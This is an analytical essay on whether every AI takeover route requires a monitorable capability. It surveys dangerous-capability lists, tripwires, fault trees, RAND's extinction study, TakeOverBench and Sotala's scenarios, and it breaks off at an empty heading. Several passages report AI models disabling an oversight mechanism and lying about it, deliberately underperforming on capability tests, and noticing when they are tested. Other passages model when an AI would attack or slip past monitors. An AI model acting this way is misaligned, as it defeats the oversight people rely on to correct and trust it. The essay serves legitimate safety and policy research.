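# Does every AI takeover scenario require an intermediate capability that could be monitored?

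## What the question means: takeover, capability and chokepoint

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer take it back. The worry dates back to the early days of computing, when Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others find such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

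Many plans for preventing an AI takeover rely on monitoring. Their premise is that AI systems would have to acquire some recognisable ability, such as hacking, weapons design or mass persuasion, before they could take control, and that testers would notice it in time. Testers look for such abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. A developer can then set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. (Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, calls these thresholds tripwires.) People mean several different things when they say that a takeover requires such an ability.

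### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Imagine AI agents that run a cloud company's servers. They copy themselves to machines elsewhere, disable the networks through which anyone could shut them off, and gain command of enough money, electricity and weaponry that no government can dislodge them. That would be a sudden takeover. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, split the classic version into five steps:

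1. Humans build an AI that can improve itself.
2. It does so repeatedly, producing ever more intelligent successors.
3. The process ends in a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.
4. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate the world.
5. It uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe.

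The takeover is complete at step 4, whatever the AI does next. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control is not a catastrophe in itself, though they grant that this is contestable.

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, with no coordinated seizure of power. Suppose that banks let AI decide who gets a loan because it is cheaper, newspapers let it choose and write the news, and ministries let it draft and administer the rules. After a few decades, there may be no demand for human labour and no officials who understand the system well enough to change it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such chain, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs to it, and eventually they cannot afford basic necessities.

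People can also lose power without an AI takeover in the sense above. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mentions the possibility that a group of humans could use AI to seize power. Everyone else would then be powerless, but humans would still hold the power.

Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for scenarios where advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Researchers distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that oversight stops functioning. Active loss corresponds roughly to a sudden takeover, and passive loss to gradual disempowerment.

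*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication. It covers only AI systems that actively seek power. The list may be good for sudden takeovers, but it can't be used to work out what a gradual loss of control would require.

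### Capability, access and propensity

A capability is something an AI system can do. An intermediate capability is one that a system must have before a given scenario can reach its end. Access is what a system has permission or connections to use, such as computers, money, credentials or weapons. Propensity is how likely a system is to attempt a harmful action.

A model that can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software has that capability wherever it runs. In a customer-service chat window, with no way to execute code or reach the internet, it lacks the access to use that capability. If an engineer gives the same model a cloud account and a terminal, it has the access. The remaining question is its propensity, meaning whether it would break into the bank without being asked.

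The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats capability, propensity and access as all necessary for loss of control. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's guidance for developers of general-purpose AI, also separates them, with one list of fourteen capabilities, another of ten propensities, and a third that includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides access into the resources a system can reach and its permission to use them.

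Experiments often mix the three. In one laboratory study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Those models were therefore able to do this, but it is much less clear how often they would do it under ordinary instructions. The study also leaves open whether they could access the oversight mechanism in a real deployment.

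Access can also substitute for capability. If a ministry puts an AI system in charge of the power grid, the system doesn't need to hack it. The capability a takeover requires therefore depends partly on how much access people have already given AI systems.

### Routes, chokepoints and covering sets

Drawing each takeover scenario as a series of steps helps show what they all require. Safety engineers do this with a fault tree, a standard tool that American regulators require for aviation and nuclear power. They put the failure they want to avoid at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

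Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2022), in *BFL*, give a small example about Covid-19 at a workplace. The virus is present if an infected worker joins the team AND the check for infection fails, OR if the team uses an infected object AND disinfection fails. This tree has two routes with two steps each. No step is on both routes, so to keep the virus out a manager must block at least one step on each, for instance by improving both the health checks and the disinfection. Any of the four possible pairs would work.

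Specialists call a route with no superfluous steps a minimal cut set. They use "path set" for a set of steps that guarantees safety if none of them happens, but "covering set" is easier to remember because the set includes at least one step from every route. In symbols, if the routes are sets of steps R₁, …, Rₙ, then a set C covers them when C ∩ Rᵢ is non-empty for every i. A chokepoint is a single step that belongs to every Rᵢ, so blocking or watching it covers every route. The Covid tree has covering sets but no chokepoint.

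Computer security researchers have done a similar analysis. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing modelled a network with two target machines, where an intruder could combine four types of attack to gain full control of a database server. The intruder needed three of the four. An intruder could succeed without the fourth, which exploited a flaw in a remote-login program, but would set off the intrusion detector. So a step that an attacker could otherwise avoid can still be a chokepoint for one who wants to stay hidden.

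When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four types of attack and more vulnerabilities and firewall settings to the example, the graph of possible attacks grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links. Finding the smallest covering set in such a graph is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They suggest an approximation that repeatedly picks the step appearing in the most uncovered routes and crosses those routes off.

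Their software could list every route because a network follows known rules. Nobody can do this for AI takeover. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes both the structure of AI risk scenarios and the values of their key parameters as "contested", so the tree depends heavily on the judgment of whoever draws it.

The fault tree that Barrett and Baum drew is a case in point. Near its top are six conditions that must all hold:

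- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds the first self-improving AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Each of these six conditions is a chokepoint, and Barrett and Baum hope such models will help people see which precursor events to monitor. But all the routes share these conditions only because the model is limited to scenarios with recursive self-improvement.

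Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) has the same feature. Every pathway on the map assumes an AI system that is used for AI research, highly capable, and inclined to scheme, which means to pursue misaligned goals covertly. Apollo Research states these conditions as the map's scope, so the map is not evidence that takeovers in general require them.

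### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

People face the same choice of structure when they estimate how likely a catastrophe is. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the two basic options. In a conjunctive model, the catastrophe requires several conditions at once, so it can be no more probable than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the catastrophe is at least as probable as the most likely of them. Joseph Carlsmith's model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI is conjunctive, with six conditions, while Nate Soares's is disjunctive.

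The two shapes can describe the same situation. If safety requires ten things to go right, any one going wrong is enough for disaster. The shape also doesn't settle the odds, as *ai doom is not only disjunctive* points out in reply to Soares. An event with ten necessary conditions can still be likely. If each condition has a probability of 0.99 and they are independent, the event has a probability of about 0.90.

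The way a model combines its conditions affects how much a defender must monitor. In a purely conjunctive model, every condition is necessary, so each one is a chokepoint and the defender can watch whichever is easiest. In a purely disjunctive model with twenty separate causes, any one of them is enough, so the defender has to watch all twenty. Real cases tend to be mixtures, such as a disaster that happens if A and B are both true, or if C is true. That structure has no chokepoint, so the defender must watch C and either A or B.

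### Three claims that sound alike

With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that people often run together:

- **Some capability:** every takeover scenario needs some intermediate capability.
- **One chokepoint:** there is one capability that all the scenarios need.
- **A short list:** a short list of capabilities includes at least one from every scenario.

The claim that every takeover requires some capability is close to trivial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises the possibility that humans deliberately release a highly agentic AI system, but even then the system would need some capability to take over. This doesn't establish that there is a chokepoint, because different takeovers could require different capabilities.

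A short list does not follow either. One can always make a list by writing down one capability for each scenario, but if the scenarios have no steps in common, the list will be as long as the number of scenarios. The one-chokepoint claim, if true, would deliver a short list immediately, with a single entry. The reverse fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose that there are only three routes to a takeover:

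- **The hacking route** needs cyber intrusion and covert planning.
- **The persuasion route** needs persuasion and covert planning.
- **The pathogen route** needs pathogen design and industrial self-sufficiency, which is the ability to keep power stations and factories running without people.

Each of the three routes needs some capability, but no single capability is needed by all three, so the one-chokepoint claim is false in this world. Covert planning comes closest, but the pathogen route doesn't need it. The short-list claim is true, because covert planning plus either pathogen design or industrial self-sufficiency is enough to cover every route.

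A larger covering set may be better to watch than the smallest one. An AI system that is good at covert planning may also be good at hiding that ability. If testers cannot measure covert planning reliably, they can drop it and watch cyber intrusion, persuasion and one step of the pathogen route instead. That makes three items rather than two, but all three may be easier to test.

A fourth route, gradual disempowerment, needs only the ability to replace human labour and judgement, which is not on any of the existing lists. Every covering set must therefore include that ability once this route is added, and the smallest covering set grows from two members to three.

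A list of three capabilities is still short, but the new one, replacing human labour and judgement, is a poor warning sign because it is what customers pay for. Any commercially successful model might have it, so an alarm tied to it would go off whether or not the world was heading for disempowerment. An alarm that is equally likely in both cases is not evidence for either. People also stop listening to such alarms. Jha and colleagues note that administrators often turn off intrusion detectors that report every suspicious event. For gradual loss of control, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the risk management downstream of the capability, in how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

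### When a step is monitorable

A covering set is therefore useful only if people can monitor the steps in it. Someone must be able to name each step in advance and measure it, the step must appear early enough for a response, and someone must be in a position to act on it.

Testers can watch only for steps that someone has thought of. Pathogen design is easy to name, but RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control as a whole, or on the best warning signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be required, and at what level.

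Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies of their eight properties, covering models released up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last criterion. The two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. Situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, was rated "weakly implausible", partly because researchers struggle to separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the same year, reports that models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. A threshold on an ability is hard to apply when two careful reviews disagree about whether the ability is present at all. Covert planning is also hard to measure because a model can underperform on purpose. Some models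 have scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

**Timing.** A warning is early enough if people have time to respond before the route is complete. Timing can decide which step to monitor when two steps cover a route equally well, as pathogen design and industrial self-sufficiency do for the pathogen route. By the time AI systems can run power stations and factories without people, they may have been able to design pathogens for years, and very little of the route would be left. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a rough scale for how late a warning is. Its five levels begin with normal operation, then move to signs that appear only in research settings, isolated incidents in real use, and consistent patterns across many incidents. People have far more time to respond to an ability that testers can find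 at the research stage than to one that first appears in deployed products.

Acting on a warning requires someone with both the power to respond and a reason to. A developer that detects a dangerous ability in its own model can restrict the model, but its competitors may not restrict theirs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pressure on companies to cut back safeguards that are costly or slow to build. Governments are under less commercial pressure, but according to RAND they have no common framework for analysing and responding to loss-of-control risks. After deployment there may be little left to do. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios people might be unable to detect an incident, trace it to its source or recover from it.

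## The case that a short list of testable capabilities is enough

The case for a short list starts from the difficulty of causing harm on a very large scale. Even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). An AI system trying to seize power would face the same obstacles. It would have to break into computers, win people over or obtain weapons, and go unnoticed until it was too late to stop. All of this takes skills that testers can check for before a company releases a model.

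Testers also don't need to know what a model would choose to do, because they can assume the worst about its goals or its users and ask whether its abilities would then be enough for extreme harm. Shevlane and colleagues propose this test as a rule of thumb for deciding which models to treat as highly dangerous. Developers can get some warning before a model is fully trained by testing the weaker models that lead up to it and repeating the tests during training.

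Very different takeover plots also seem to require the same few skills. An AI system that empties bank accounts, one that builds a pathogen and one that manipulates a government would all have to make long plans and avoid detection. If that holds generally, a handful of tests could cover many scenarios, including some that nobody has thought of. This is probably the best argument that a short list is enough, since no one can write down every route to a takeover.

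Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, drew up an early list of nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence;
- deception;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- political strategy;
- weapons acquisition;
- long-horizon planning;
- AI development;
- situational awareness;
- self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of a controlled environment, earning money and renting computers to run more AI systems.

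They called the list non-exhaustive and left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, though these could matter too. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, but left it to later research to identify the most dangerous combinations. In 2024, Mary Phuong, one of the 21 authors, and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which ran tests of this kind on Google's Gemini models.

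### If-then commitments and tripwires

A test is of little use if nothing happens when a model passes it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments", which attach consequences to the result. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development if those safeguards are missing. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that customers can't easily get it to do so.

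By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this type, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to have one. None of the three had explained how it chose its capabilities. Karnofsky tried to supply the missing reasoning with five criteria for a good tripwire. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

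1. There is a plausible story in which a widely deployed model with this capability, and no special safeguards, adds to the risks society already faces.
2. The safeguards that would bring the risk down are costly or take long preparation. If they are quick and cheap, developers should simply adopt them now.
3. Without those safeguards, there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
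4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a very hard test.
5. The capability might appear relatively soon.

The damage criterion rules out many capabilities, because the damage has to stay high even after people react. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. It would cause some early losses, but banks would then spend more on detection, possibly using the same AI, and might contain the problem before the damage grew too large. To satisfy the fifth criterion, he mostly considers abilities that some humans already have, and pictures the AI as a remote worker who can write code and talk to people but can't turn up in person.

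Six candidates came out of this, in four domains.

| Domain | Tripwire capability | Potential damage | Hardest practical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | Trillions of dollars, judging by Covid-19 | The model guides an amateur through a safe task of similar difficulty |
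| Chemical and biological weapons | Raising several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | Possibly well above a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts |
| Cyber operations | Raising a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Professionals attempt top-tier attacks on organisations that have agreed to it |
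| Cyber operations | Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year | Security researchers work with the model, and testers see whether they find many more flaws |
| Persuasion | Changing far more votes or opinions per dollar than professionals can now | Hard to quantify, such as loss of trust in elections | Randomised experiments against the best existing methods |
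| Autonomy | Doing all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or greatly accelerating AI progress by other means | Speculative, up to extinction | Realistic research tasks, plus tracking whether overall progress speeds up |

The dollar figures are a rough filter. Karnofsky and his collaborators made informal estimates, and he says no one had yet published an in-depth model of any of these threats. He thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others. His main reference point for them is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that cost an estimated $10 billion, just enough to reach the lower of his two thresholds.

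Karnofsky calls the tests in the last column limit evals, the hardest evaluations that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as written questions about pathogens. Failing an easy test is reassuring, because a model that can't answer basic questions can't guide an amateur through the whole process either. Passing one is much weaker evidence of danger, since the model might still fail at every later stage. As models improve, developers need harder tests to show that a model is safe, and the limit eval is the last one available. If a model passes that too, he argues, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the tripwire capability and act accordingly.

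Such tests have a precedent in nuclear weapons policy. In the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The laboratory wanted to find out how easily a country without a weapons programme might do the same.

Karnofsky has since become less confident about the "if" half of these commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026, he writes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross. By then he worked at Anthropic, which had tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after further work, including a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling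 evidence that the risk was high. A tripwire can still prompt precautions in that situation, but it won't do much to persuade other companies or governments to take them.

### Why automated AI research stands in for other capabilities

Karnofsky's list has only six tripwires for all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, partly because he leaves out a capability when another one on the list is a good proxy or early warning for it. The most worrying kind of persuasion, for example, is an AI talking a company's employees into switching off its safeguards, which would be difficult to test directly. But researchers can measure the cost of changing a vote, and a sharp fall in that cost would suggest that more extreme persuasion might follow.

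AI R&D automation, meaning AI that does the research and engineering behind better AI, is the only tripwire in the autonomy domain, which covers AI systems that build up significant resources without humans involved. Karnofsky gives several reasons for using it as a proxy for the rest of the domain.

The best-known scenario is a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research. A leading company's core research team has perhaps a few hundred people. A model that could replace them could run in enough copies to add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers or more. AI progress might then speed up dramatically and produce systems far better than humans at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, so this one capability could quickly lead to all the others on the list.

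Karnofsky would keep the tripwire even if the feedback loop turned out not to be a risk. He expects AI to automate AI research before other fields such as robotics or surveillance, because developers are especially likely to train for it, experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical. A system that can carry out a large research project must be able to solve unexpected problems and coordinate many steps. It would need the same abilities for other ambitious projects, including hostile ones.

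These arguments support different conclusions. If the feedback loop is the danger, every route through it requires AI R&D automation, so watching for that automation covers all of those routes. For the remaining routes, the tripwire works only if AI R&D skills arrive first. Karnofsky says there is "some reason to think" they will arrive before more general research skills, which is a reasonable forecast but could be wrong. If ordinary training by human researchers produced a model that was excellent at covert planning but mediocre at AI research, the AI R&D tripwire would give no warning. Karnofsky names planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible further tripwires, and suggests that tests with long research projects already partly measure them.

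### Which capabilities are necessary

A capability can be dangerous without being necessary for AI to cause human extinction. The think tank RAND looked for the necessary ones in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

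Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand who could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The most certain of these methods would be to manufacture a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, and heat the planet until no one could live on it.

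The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

In the literature on short lists, RAND makes the strongest claim that the listed items are necessary, but only its last two items are clearly capabilities. The first is a propensity and the second is a form of access. A dangerous-capability evaluation could therefore test for about half of the list.

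Some capabilities on the list can also substitute for others. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports a claim from the RAND study that an AI spreading pathogens would need either human assistance or generally capable robots. An AI with enough robots might have much less need to persuade anyone, although it would still have to avoid detection.

RAND's list is also about extinction, which is a much more demanding outcome than a takeover. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, argues that an AI already in control wouldn't need advanced technology. It could order part of the population to kill the rest, taking as long as it liked. If this is right, an AI could take over while people still ran the power stations for it. The ability to survive without people,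 one of the two capabilities on the list, would matter only later and so wouldn't be required for a takeover.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer to the question of takeover by listing seven capabilities relevant to undermining human control and keeping people from regaining it: agentic capabilities (acting and planning autonomously), deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It doesn't treat each of these as necessary, but it claims that AI systems would need some way to get around oversight, would probably have to operate on their own for long periods, and would have to keep running when people tried to shut them down. This is a good argument for the short-list view, because it is hard to imagine a system seizing power against human resistance without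 doing all three.

Experts disagree about how good a system would have to be at each capability. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found no consensus on which combinations would be sufficient. It added that better oversight raises the level of capability an AI would need, while access to critical infrastructure lowers it. So a threshold that is cautious for one company could be too high for another that gives the same model more access.

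The lists also change. The 2025 edition listed ten capabilities. Three of them, AI development, offensive cyber capabilities and general R&D, are absent from the table in the 2026 edition, though that edition discusses cyberattacks and automated AI research elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published six months later, lists both, along with the ability to earn or seize money and computing power.

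Some of this may matter less because the capabilities overlap. Uuk and colleagues call autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control and note that situational awareness lets a model act more autonomously. Autonomous replication also depends on situational awareness, since a model must know something about itself and its surroundings to copy itself. A tester who measures one of these abilities well therefore also learns something about the others.

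### From capabilities to takeover scenarios

TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026, connects such a list to specific scenarios. Its founders are the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, a group that advocates a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems. They took the nine capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues, looked for a public benchmark for each, and then worked out which capabilities four takeover scenarios would require:

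- **Weapons of mass destruction:** situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation and several others.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** the same four, plus others.
- **Self-improvement:** AI development.
- **Collusion between AIs in powerful positions:** long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.

On TakeOverBench's map of capabilities to takeover scenarios, a list of two capabilities is enough, although TakeOverBench doesn't calculate this itself. Every scenario except self-improvement requires long-horizon planning, and self-improvement requires AI development, so each of the four scenarios requires at least one of the two. Situational awareness could replace long-horizon planning on the list. The one-chokepoint claim is false on this map, because self-improvement requires only AI development and collusion doesn't require it.

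That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor AI, but it depends on the four scenarios being representative. The website describes each as one of many ways a takeover might happen, and a fifth scenario that needed neither long-term planning nor AI development would make the list longer. The map's self-improvement entry also leaves out later steps, since an AI that had improved itself would presumably still have to hack, persuade or build something to take power. The entry includes only the ability that starts the process, but that is the right ability to monitor for an early warning.

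TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* also states that takeovers like the one it describes "become possible" once AIs have the listed capabilities. Judging how close that is requires knowing what benchmark score counts as having each capability. In the launch announcement, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the founders say that nobody knows exactly where these red lines are.

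TakeOverBench's score for long-horizon planning depends heavily on which task length counts as 100%. The score is based on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how long a task can be, in hours of work by a human expert, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. At launch, TakeOverBench set 100% at eight hours. A commenter then explained that METR did not consider eight hours enough for a takeover and used 40 as a working lower bound, but later softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold. One reason for the higher figure was that people can't start a viable company with plans that take only about a week of work. The website switched to 40 hours within days. Claude Opus 4.5, at about 4.8 hours, scores 12% on the new scale and would have scored 60% on the old one.

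Other scores have different problems. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* uses a forecasting test as a stand-in for political strategy and has no benchmark for deception. The best scores it shows for persuasion and self-proliferation come from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each was 13 months old when the page was compiled, so the scores are very weak evidence about newer models.

### Where the lists agree

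The table below compares five of the lists. It leaves out TakeOverBench, which takes its capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues. For Karnofsky's list, it counts only the six tripwires he proposed.

| Capability | Shevlane and colleagues | Karnofsky | RAND's extinction study | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *2026 Singapore Consensus* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
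| Deception or evading oversight | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term planning and autonomous action | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Replicating or acquiring resources | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| AI research and development | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Situational awareness | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Weapons development or acquisition | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
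| Political strategy | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Theory of mind | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Operating without human maintainers | – | – | Yes | – | – |

Persuasion is the only capability on all five lists, but the term means different things across them. Karnofsky's tripwire concerns the cost of changing votes and opinions, whereas RAND's AI has to recruit accomplices for a project that would kill them. A model could be very good at swaying voters and still be hopeless at recruiting those accomplices. Deception or evading oversight is on every list except Karnofsky's, largely because most of his tripwires concern what people could do with a model, and in those cases the human attacker can do the hiding.

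The agreement among the five lists is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its list. The 2025 edition of that report credits researchers "often from leading AI companies", and Karnofsky consulted the teams at those companies who work on tripwires. RAND's team worked backwards from the catastrophe, and its list is the only one of the five to include the ability to operate without human maintainers. Another group using that approach might well find something else that the usual lists omit.

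The authors also make different claims about their lists. RAND claims that its capabilities are necessary, but only for extinction. TakeOverBench presents its capabilities as required for its scenarios and enough to make them possible. Shevlane and colleagues claim only that most of theirs are useful for gaining influence or threatening security. Karnofsky claims that a widely deployed model with any of his would create a serious risk unless developers took precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its seven capabilities "relevant to loss of control".

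None of these works argues directly that its list covers every serious route to a takeover, though the short-list view depends on that claim. Karnofsky comes closest, observing that all the major efforts he knows of to set tripwires or test for dangerous capabilities fall into his four domains or similar ones. That is good evidence that test designers agree, but they could all have missed the same route. Shevlane and colleagues also leave out some routes on purpose, excluding risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, on the grounds that testing a model reveals less about them.

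## The case that one route can replace another

One objection to relying on a list of dangerous capabilities is that a capable planner who finds one route blocked will look for another. If a company stops an AI system from hacking a bank, the system might trick an employee into revealing a password, or make the money by trading. This objection is more fundamental than the concern that a list could have accidental omissions, which a better list would fix.

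AI alignment researchers call a version of this the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes how it can arise when designers try to forbid bad behaviour. Suppose an AI ranks plan X highest, and its designers add a penalty P to exclude everything like X. The AI may then choose X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

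Monitoring can still work in some cases where an AI switches routes, since hacking a bank and tricking its employee both take covert planning. A short list of capabilities to monitor fails only if the substitute route requires none of them. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argues that people can already name many different routes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, argue that an AI may take a route that nobody can identify in advance.

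### Sotala's many routes

Critics often take a takeover story like Barrett and Baum's five steps, reject one premise and dismiss the whole risk. In response, Sotala (2019) sets out alternatives to the steps in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, so that rejecting a premise rules out only one route.

Sotala also sets a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. He points out that an AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself would not have a decisive strategic advantage, because it would not dominate anything. He therefore introduces the major strategic advantage, which is enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society, with serious harm worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Such a catastrophe falls short of a takeover, since the survivors might still shut the AI down. But it could make a later takeover easier, because a society in turmoil is worse at coordinating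 against the next AI that gets out of control.

An AI doesn't have to be better than humans at everything to reach either level. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a blog post about the chapter, Sotala calls the abilities that would be enough "crucial capabilities". He discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and says there are no doubt others. One can lead to another, since a manipulative AI could recruit people with the skills it lacks. How capable the AI must be depends on the world's defences, and it may not need superhuman ability, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

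The table shows the main choices in Sotala's scheme.

| Question | Options |
| --- | --- |
| How does the AI become powerful enough? | Spare hardware lets it run in huge numbers; it designs ever faster hardware; it designs ever smarter successors; many AIs trade with each other and outgrow humanity; people gradually hand over power; it is good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation |
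| How does it become free to act? | It escapes by manipulating people or exploiting a technical flaw; people release it for profit, for crime or terrorism, on ethical grounds, out of desperation, because they think it is too weak to do harm, or because they trust its values; it officially only gives advice, but nobody dares to overrule it |
| How large is its advantage? | Decisive or major |
| How many AIs are involved? | One or several |

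Counting each option separately gives 8 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 288 combinations. Some make little sense, such as a single AI trading with itself, but with so many combinations, refuting one story achieves little. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala concludes that blocking one pathway isn't enough and people have to deal with all of them.

The 288 scenarios share parts, so a set of alarms that covers them all needs only the eight sources of power in the first row. The usual lists already include several, such as cyberattacks and AI research. Sources that don't depend on what a single model can do are harder to cover. Sotala cites an estimate by J. Storrs Hall that a community of trading AIs might grow from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade. Each AI in that community could pass every test for dangerous capabilities while the community overtook humanity.

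The second row is a bigger problem for capability tests. Only two of its nine options require the AI to break out, while in the other seven people let it act or stop overruling it. Sotala gives the military example of moving from a human "in the loop", who must approve each potentially lethal action, to a human "on the loop", who can only intervene. Some missile defence systems already give people only seconds to override the computer's plan. A test of whether a model can escape its developer's servers would give no warning of this kind of handover.

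Sotala also considers when an AI would turn against people. He uses a simple model from Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and each U is the value it expects from the corresponding outcome. An AI with a small chance might still attack if it expected its developers to delete it soon, or a rival AI to seize power first, because cooperating would then be worth little. A developer who sets a threshold at the level where a takeover would probably succeed could therefore face an attempt well before any model reaches it, and even a failed attempt might kill millions of people.

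### Means that nobody can name

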